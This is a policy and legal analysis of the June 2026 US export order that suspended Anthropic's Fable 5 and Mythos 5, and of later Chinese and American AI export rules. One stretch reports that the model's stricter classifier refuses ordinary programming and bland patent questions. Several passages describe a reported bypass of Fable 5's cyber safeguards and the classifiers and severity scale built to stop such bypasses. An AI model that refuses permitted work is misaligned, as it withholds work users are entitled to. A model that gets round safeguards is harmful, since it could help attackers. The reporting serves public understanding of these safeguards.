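Anthropic itself set the first limit of 2026 on who could use its strongest model. By April it had Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to sell to the public and gave it to a selected group under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems and web browsers. HSF Kramer puts the group at a few dozen, including cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government, and cites reports that the model had found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

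A foreign government that wanted the model had to ask Anthropic, a San Francisco company, for it. The European Union negotiated for weeks before the company offered it access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release on 9 June. Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April, is easy to confuse with them. HSF Kramer, for example, calls it Mythos 5, which wrongly implies that selected customers had used the restricted model for two months before the department acted.

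### A review that companies could decline

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that created a review of powerful models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which it would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed it. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer would choose together. Chatham House reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that lobbying shortened the period.

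All of this was voluntary. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a major developer could therefore decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

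Section 3(c) protected developers less than it seemed to. It governs only how to read that one section, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. Those powers included export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### Two versions of one model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had moved, since less than three months earlier it had considered no existing safeguard good enough for a model of this kind.

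Several layers of protection separated the public version from the restricted one. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to be attempts to attack computers. It set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. It kept customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, which put some customers off. Because Anthropic ran the service, it could adjust the classifiers at any time, which it could not do with the model it had handed to the Pentagon.

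The American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had all tested the safeguards before the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the launch. If so, the government had done much the kind of review that the executive order described and then changed its mind within the week.

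### The letter of 12 June

At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, like those the Commerce Department had sent to chip companies in 2022. According to Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic could send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any other country or supply either model to a foreign person anywhere.

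HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the order covered transfers within a single foreign country and deemed exports to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could apply for a licence through the department's online portal, and the licence requirement would last until the department replaced or cancelled it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic described the order as effective immediately.

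Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The concern is that a lawful customer will pass the item on to a forbidden one, which is known as diversion.

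Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter named the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg reported that it gave no basis for the restrictions. He apparently asserted the kind of risk that the regulation requires without offering facts to support it. A rule about the spies of a few countries is also an odd basis for an order covering Canadians and Danes. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him for the technical evaluations behind the finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies a technology as "emerging".

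### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not bar Anthropic from serving American citizens, but by midnight nobody could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this the "net effect" of the order. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An online service can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but location doesn't prove nationality. A French student in Ohio was a foreign person under the order, and an American on holiday in Paris wasn't, although sending him the model there might still count as an export. A Canadian with a US green card was exempt wherever he had been born. Anthropic also sold access to companies that built the model into their own products, so it often had no direct contact with the person using it. It faced penalties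 for each violation and had no time to check users' passports, so it could be sure of complying only by turning the models off. The order didn't cover its older models, which stayed available, so the hospital in Toronto would have switched to an older version.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable off the market for everyone and used export law knowing that Anthropic could obey only by closing it. There is some evidence for this. An official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own computer security, which he thought might take a few weeks. An American criminal with a powerful hacking tool threatens federal networks as much as a foreign one, so this concern has little to do with exports. But the remark doesn't show that Lutnick knew how Anthropic sorted its users.

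The company has since prepared for another such order. HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy so it can collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If it starts checking, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would lose their main reason to complain.

### The dispute over the safeguards

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells its models, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. Both sides agree that the report existed but disagree about how serious its findings were.

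Rozenshtein recounts the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused the government's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. On this account the export order was a last resort. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow fault, and that the flaws found with the technique were minor and already known. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first contacted Anthropic on the Friday of the order, which would have left little time for a refusal. The four House members asked Lutnick when the government first raised the matter and whether Anthropic had a chance to respond.

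After two weeks of joint review, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) went slightly further than the company's first statement, acknowledging that in one case the model had also produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. But every other model the company tried, including smaller models of its own and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could do the same. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists had meanwhile asked the government to lift the restrictions.

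The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the particular fault, although most of it comes from Anthropic. It doesn't show that the safeguards would have held against a better attack. When Anthropic released the model, it said it expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in the government had raised this with it.

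### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic chose to negotiate. It had filed confidentially to go public, and a long court case over its best products would have been expensive even if it won. Its technical staff met officials almost every day.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, having decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The licence requirement no longer applied to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Access now depended on a person's employer, which avoided the problem of checking nationality. The approved organisations were all American, so a Brazilian utility could not use the model, but a Brazilian engineer at an approved American utility could. Axios' *Commerce Department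 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, did not change.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. "A license is no longer required", he wrote on X, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 stayed narrow because Anthropic was still working with the government on extending it to the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, although it no longer needed a licence to admit them.

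The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's help. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, and an older model answers the blocked requests instead. But it also blocks ordinary programming work more often. A columnist in the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* found that Fable refused bland questions about pharmaceutical patents and seemed even more sensitive after its return.

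Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the testing. It would report serious bypasses and misuse quickly and set aside computing power for the government's research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses.

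In his letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw for Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". So a company that breaks what it calls voluntary commitments may lose its foreign customers the same evening. The executive order had ruled out using its voluntary scheme to create a licensing system, but this arrangement gave the department much of the power of a licensing authority over one developer.

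### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It had planned a full public launch but delayed it at the government's request. About 20 organisations got access at first, all approved by the White House, according to Steptoe. The list was secret and nobody could apply to join it.

OpenAI complied but objected to the procedure, saying that such access should not become "the long-term default". It expected wider release within weeks. No export order backed the request, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest products in one evening. HSF Kramer therefore doubts that the review is voluntary in practice.

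The government probably preferred the request it made to OpenAI to an order like the one it sent Anthropic. The Commerce Department had to cite a statute in its letter to Anthropic, and lawyers could check the letter against it. When a company agrees to delay a launch, a court has little to review, and foreign customers may never learn which agency asked for what. Staggering a release also does less damage than withdrawing a model, since nobody has yet built anything on the unreleased model.

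### What Anthropic was supposed to be exporting

An export normally involves something leaving the country. When a doctor in Toronto queries a model in Virginia, the question and answer cross the border, but the model stays in Virginia. For the order to be lawful, something in that exchange has to count as an export or a "release" of controlled technology. Commerce could argue that the weights, certain answers or the use of the model itself qualifies, and each choice would cover different people.

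| What counts as the export | Indian engineer at Anthropic in California | Doctor in Toronto | French student in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The weights** | Licence needed if she handles them | No licence | No licence |
| **Certain dangerous answers** | Licence needed for those answers | Licence needed for those answers | Licence needed for those answers |
| **Remote use** | Licence needed for any use | Licence needed for any use | Licence needed for any use |

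The weights are the strongest candidate, but controlling them would not have affected the doctor or the student. It would have affected only Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom were presumably needed to repair the fault. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce could not have used the existing control on weights because it had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but that rule was still in the regulations, unenforced, until November. The rule would not have helped Lutnick anyway, because it placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet.

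The department's 2014 opinion on cloud software left room to treat some of a model's answers as exports, such as instructions for building controlled equipment for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein takes that argument seriously. But Lutnick's order applied to the models themselves and identified no controlled equipment they could help make. Nearly everything people ask a general model for, such as a summary of a lease, is not controlled.

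The government could reply that it can't know in advance which answers will be dangerous and must therefore block them all. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the filters fail, which the two sides disputed. The argument also conflicts with the department's own rules. When the department revised its definition of a release in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed.

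Only the broadest theory, that remote use is itself an export, would support the whole order. The department had rejected that theory for cloud computing in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies rely on all three opinions, which were still on the department's website. The firm also says the department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

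The government's best reply relies on distillation, which Anthropic had given as a reason for barring Chinese-owned customers. If enough answers can reproduce the model's abilities, perhaps each answer releases a small piece of it. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Experts can laboriously work back from a compiled program to something like its source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States leave out compiled programs, though they cover source code. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so a rule against it could limit how many one customer may ask, and would have no reason to stop a student from asking one.

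The broad theory has another difficulty, because the regulations don't cover published software and information. If Fable 5 released its technology by answering questions, Anthropic had been releasing it since 9 June to anybody who signed up, which looks somewhat like publication. If answering questions didn't release the technology, there was no export. The government might answer that Fable 5 was never open to everyone, because Anthropic barred customers in China and elsewhere. It could argue this more easily for Mythos 5, which only selected partners had.

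Other laws are no better suited to controlling foreign access to AI models. The Treasury Department can restrict some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia, but the emergency powers statute that authorizes those sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead add models with specified abilities to its public control list, using a category for newly identified items. Every developer would then know which models were covered, but it would still be unclear whether using a listed model remotely is an export.

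### The bill on remote access

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, was a response to Chinese companies that could not import advanced American processors and were renting them in data centres elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the department did not regard cloud computing as an export. The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, said in his office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that under the rules as written, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items".

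The bill would let the department require licenses for remote access and punish violations. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the department could use the power where remote access might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A model's weights on an American server are technology inside the United States, so a chat with the model could plausibly count as remote access to them, although the sponsors were thinking of rented processors.

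Critics of the June order treat the bill as an admission that the department lacked this power. The bill is decent evidence of that, particularly with Lawler's explanation, but only one chamber has passed it, and Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. The department's three opinions are better evidence because the department wrote them itself.

The Senate had still not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It was not among the three China measures that negotiators had agreed to put in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's early December report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Unless the Senate passes it, the department would have to defend another order like the June one under the same statute.

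### Legion's lawsuit

The only known legal challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that had used Fable 5 to build its software for lawyers. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". The company argued that its competitors would gain ground it could never win back in such a fast-moving market.

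Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. It claimed that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under both the export control statute and the emergency powers statute, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. To win on the first point, it would have had to persuade a court to read "release" and "export" narrowly, and the department's case was weakest there.

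An order that lasts only 18 days is very hard to test in court, even for a customer it badly hurts. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion had its model back by then. Courts normally dismiss a dispute that has ended, as the Supreme Court did with the Microsoft warrant in 2018, and there is no reported ruling on whether using a model remotely is an export. Courts make an exception for conduct that is likely to recur but too brief to litigate. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Legion argue for the exception, although the government could have answered that any new order would rest on new facts.

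### Added risk or mere capability

Lutnick never published the test he applied. Hoefer describes two that a government could use. Under the first, it considers how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under the second, it considers only whether the model has a sensitive capability, even if other tools offer the same capability.

Anthropic relied on the first test, arguing that if a Chinese company's model can reproduce the demonstration in Amazon's report, closing Fable 5 to foreigners denies attackers nothing and makes American firms lose customers. The Diffusion Rule exempted closed models less capable than the best open one for a similar reason. The first of four criteria in Anthropic's proposed scale for bypasses, "capability gain", addresses the same question. The others are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work an attacker must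 add, and how easily people can find the technique.

Under the second test, Anthropic's comparison is irrelevant, because the model behind Fable 5 clearly could find and exploit software flaws. Supporters of this test can argue that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of added risk may act too late. The test is also easier to apply, because officials need to examine only the model in question, while the first test requires them to know what every other model in the world can do that month. Hoefer expects this convenience to push agencies towards the second test even if the first is wiser. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so the second test would let officials restrict almost any of them and leave them to choose which.

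Neither test fits what the government did in June. If capability alone were enough, it should also have restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, but that model stayed on sale. Judging added risk requires a comparison with other models, and officials never published one. They may have been worried about the underlying Mythos model, which Anthropic itself described as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. That would be a sensible reason to restrict it, and it would imply that they didn't trust the safeguards around Fable 5 to hold.

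### Who should be able to stop a release

The case for the order rests mostly on the need to act quickly. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the argument from an export lawyer's point of view. Export control has always covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and if officials believe that a fault has opened a dangerous tool to foreigners, the cautious course is to "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". A wrongly suspended model can return in three weeks, as Fable 5 did, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid can't be undone, and officials can't tell on a Friday afternoon whether a reported fault is narrow. A company about to sell shares also has little incentive to withdraw its best product over a doubt.

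Opponents replied that nobody outside the department could tell what the rule was. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't decide whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Revenge was hard to rule out after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, especially since Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. An uneven or unexplained order may also lead developers to try to please officials when they should be making their models safer.

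The order also harmed security in some ways. It cut off foreign defenders along with foreign attackers, and the European Union lost its access to Mythos days after getting it. Chatham House argues that excluding allied governments and their AI safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on. Under the order's wording, the British institute that had helped test Fable's safeguards would have needed a licence to keep testing them.

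The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port or a warehouse. That is true of published weights but seems wrong about hosted models. Anthropic's servers were a much better chokepoint than a port, and the company closed them to the whole world in a few hours. That ease is a reason to want rules about when a government may order such a shutdown.

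Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had taken a middle position in an essay a few days before he received the letter. He wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. After the order, Anthropic repeated that it favoured such a power if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the order as the wrong sort of control, but it had endorsed the principle before it had anything to gain from doing so.

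Rozenshtein reaches a similar conclusion from the legal side. He thought the government had at least a plausible legal basis for the June order, more than it had for the supply chain designation, but still concluded that Congress must write the standards if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off. With such standards, unlike under the June order, a developer would know before release which tests its model had to pass, someone other than the deciding official would assess the evidence, and the developer could appeal quickly. The law could still allow emergency suspensions that lapse unless the government justifies them within a few days.

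Such a statute would be slower, and it would require the government to disclose something about its evidence, which intelligence agencies dislike. Congress could give Legion a hearing, but because the statute would be American, a doctor in Toronto would probably have no more say than in June unless the law made officials weigh the harm to users abroad.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican who signed the June letter to Lutnick, also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of powerful models. His Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised draft outline on 19 November that would set a federal minimum for developers' safeguards and generally let states enforce laws at least as strict.

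## October and November 2026: China and the United States choose what to control

Anthropic closed two models to everyone in June because it could not sort their users by nationality. That autumn, China and the United States each wrote rules that depend on facts officials can check more easily than a user's nationality. On 16 October China proposed requiring licences to export copies of its most powerful models, while letting foreigners keep using the models over the internet. On 19 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that do a lot of work for Chinese companies. In the same rule it abolished its control on model weights, which it had never enforced.

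### China's draft catalogue

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists technologies that companies may not export at all and others that they need a licence to export. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), officials have recently used the catalogue mostly for processes in which China dominates world production, such as making magnets and refining rare earths. The catalogue already covered software as well. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

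In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 more technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that would be prohibited and 17 that would be restricted. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited ones include programs that write malicious code and keep altering it to escape detection, if they can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need an export licence. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because it could do this.

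MOFCOM called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thought it "more than routine maintenance", since the list covers industries where China's lead is growing. The ministries also ordered companies to start registering exports of the 40 technologies immediately, while the additions were still a draft. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which they had done that.

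### The three tests for a restricted model

For large models, the licence requirement would cover the weights and much of what a developer normally keeps private: important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model would be restricted if it met any of three tests.

The first is training computation of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure the Americans had used in the Diffusion Rule. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that the largest used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of the threshold.

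The second test, size, would restrict any model with at least two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models that qualify: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The two tests give such different results because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, favour a design called mixture of experts, in which a very large model uses only a small share of its parameters for each word it reads or writes.

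A standard estimate of training computation is about six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The name of Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, about 95 billion of them active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this kind, the computation would be 6 × (95 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (40 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, less than a quarter of the threshold. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, the same text would take about 5.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, nearly six times the threshold. Officials who looked only at computation would therefore miss the models that China's leading companies build.

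A developer could avoid the rule by keeping its model just under two trillion parameters. This would put the developer at a disadvantage, because the leading companies are building larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

The third test is "global leading capability", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten. The ranking can come from mainstream testing organisations or large industry platforms, and it can measure overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of calls users make worldwide, safety, training efficiency or something else. The ministries did not name a ranking body, and the existing ones often disagree. A cheap, popular model could be restricted because of its call volume while several better models were not. An unchanged model could also become restricted if a competitor above it dropped out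 of a ranking. The test's advantage over the other two is that it moves with the frontier, so nobody has to update a number every year.

A model of any size can also need a licence because of its training data. The ministries would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law, and restrict those trained on "important data", whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this would apply to exporting the weights even if the data stayed in China. Models in which important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material would be exempt if the developer takes safety measures, the data did not substantially improve core technical abilities in its field, and the model does not reproduce it. Another exception covers important data that anybody can lawfully obtain. The law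 firm treats being very large and being trained on important data as separate grounds, either of which would be enough, though some press reports, including the one in The Straits Times, read as though a model had to meet both.

### Use abroad is free, a copy abroad needs a licence

MOFCOM published answers to reporters' questions along with the draft, and the technology site IT Home printed the answers in full. A spokesperson said that whether the rules cover a Chinese company's sale of a model abroad depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website, a programming interface or an online software service does not move it. A lightweight version on the user's own device is also outside the controls, but installing the full model abroad is an export.

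Suppose the Toronto hospital wanted a restricted Chinese model instead of an American one. Under the draft and the ministry's answers, its four options would fare as follows:

| How the hospital gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| **Over the internet, from servers in China** | No technology export, so no licence |
| **From the Chinese developer's own cloud in Canada** | An export, but with an automatic licence |
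| **A closed copy on the hospital's servers** | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| **Weights published for anyone** | An automatic licence to publish; no control on what is already public |

An automatic licence is close to a notification: Xinhua, the state news agency, quotes a MOFCOM phrase for it that roughly means the company can export as soon as it reports the export. The same would apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad and to joint research that uses foreign resources. MOFCOM also promised further help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, if they are meant to build AI capacity or share technology.

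The scheme is almost the reverse of the June order. Lutnick's letter stopped a doctor in Toronto from asking a model a question, whereas China would let her use one freely and step in only if her hospital wanted the weights on its own machines. The ministry justified easier terms for a company's own cloud by saying that the risk there is relatively controllable. These terms also suit the Chinese government, because a Chinese company that holds the only copies can monitor how customers use the model and switch it off, and Beijing can order it to do either. Such an order would not reach a hospital with its own copy.

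But leaving hosted access unrestricted doesn't fit well with the reasons MOFCOM gave. It worried about attackers using AI against critical infrastructure, and an attacker may get what he needs from a hosted model's answers without having its weights. Hosted access also puts Chinese companies' know-how at risk, if protecting that is also an aim, because rivals can distil a model from its answers to a great many questions. MOFCOM would be relying on developers' own filters to deal with both problems. In exchange, Chinese companies keep their foreign customers, and the government avoids having to check the nationality of millions of users.

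The ministry's assurance about hosted access also applied only to models in the restricted class. It did not cover models trained on core data, and the draft would prohibit exporting those models outright.

### The register already in force

HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal on 3 December, 18 days after the comment period closed. But the duty to register has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect.

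A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses a technology in China for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It has to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at roughly what price, and it must include exports that it had begun but not finished. Through registration, the ministry learns who is exporting what before it settles the final rules, but registration isn't permission, and the announcement sets no test that an export has to pass. Akin warned in late November that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

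The part about foreign owners resembles a recent case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that was founded in China and had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the sale on security grounds, and the companies had to reverse it. ChinaTalk argues that under the new rules Beijing could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence, and that a company could not avoid this by moving its headquarters. That will apply only to listed technology, and only once the catalogue is final. Until then a seller has to register, though officials who read the entry could still open the kind of review that ended the Manus deal.

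Registration did not stop releases. On 22 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered and then completed open releases and licences to foreign users, according to IT Home's later report, *DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered* (2026). This was an official outlet reporting good news about an official policy, but two companies did get through the process within a week. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights and sharing code inside a corporate group.

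Companies also changed what they released. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026), report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. The draft probably had some influence on these decisions, but it can't fully explain them. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had already carried out security reviews of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the announcement. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since it can charge for hosted access to a model that nobody can download.

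### The American rule of 19 November

Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips were renting them in other countries, and a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access was still pending in the US Senate. The department acted without it, through a rule that BIS (2026) said would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The bureau added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation.

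The rule applies to exports of chips, not to the renting of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any data centre in the world if the seller knows that the centre provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, and American export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. Sending a chip to Malaysia is clearly an export, so the department does not have to rely on the argument that using a computer remotely is an export, which was the weak point in its June order.

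"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The bureau calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units. A data centre can therefore provide a Chinese company with about 760 H100s before the licence requirement applies.

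That is a small number by the standards of frontier developers. Running nonstop at full rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and real training runs are far less efficient. The chips are more useful for running a finished model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 at one byte each takes at least 35 chips, and 750 could hold about 21 copies. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips in one place to serve a moderate number of foreign customers, but not enough to train a model that would rival the leaders.

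Operators cannot easily stay under the limit by dividing the work between buildings. The bureau adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as one system. Two linked sites that each supply 400 H100s to a Chinese company would exceed the limit only when counted together. Once a data centre is over the limit, the requirement appears to cover every advanced chip sent there, including those meant for other customers. An operator that needs regular deliveries therefore has a strong reason to turn Chinese customers away or serve them from a separate site.

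The requirement also covers chips that an owner resells, or turns over to Chinese customers, after delivery. Exporters cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a little American content. The bureau also kept a provision from the Diffusion Rule that applies its chip controls worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology. This matters because Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user.

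The rule seems to leave one gap inside the United States. It covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a chip that an American company installs in Virginia. A Chinese company could then still rent computing power there, though American officials could at least inspect the data centre and issue orders to its owner.

### Five more countries and a 90-day deadline

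The bureau separately added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. The requirements apply regardless of the customer's nationality, so a Brazilian university would need a licence even for chips it meant to use itself. If the seller reports the transaction, however, buyers headquartered in the United States and the local subsidiaries of American companies can qualify for an exclusion. The exclusion gives American operators an advantage over local ones and leaves more of the five countries' computing power with companies that Washington can give orders to at home, the jurisdictional hooks that Richardson and colleagues had counted.

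The rule also restores older requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The partners in Stargate UAE therefore still need American permission for their chips.

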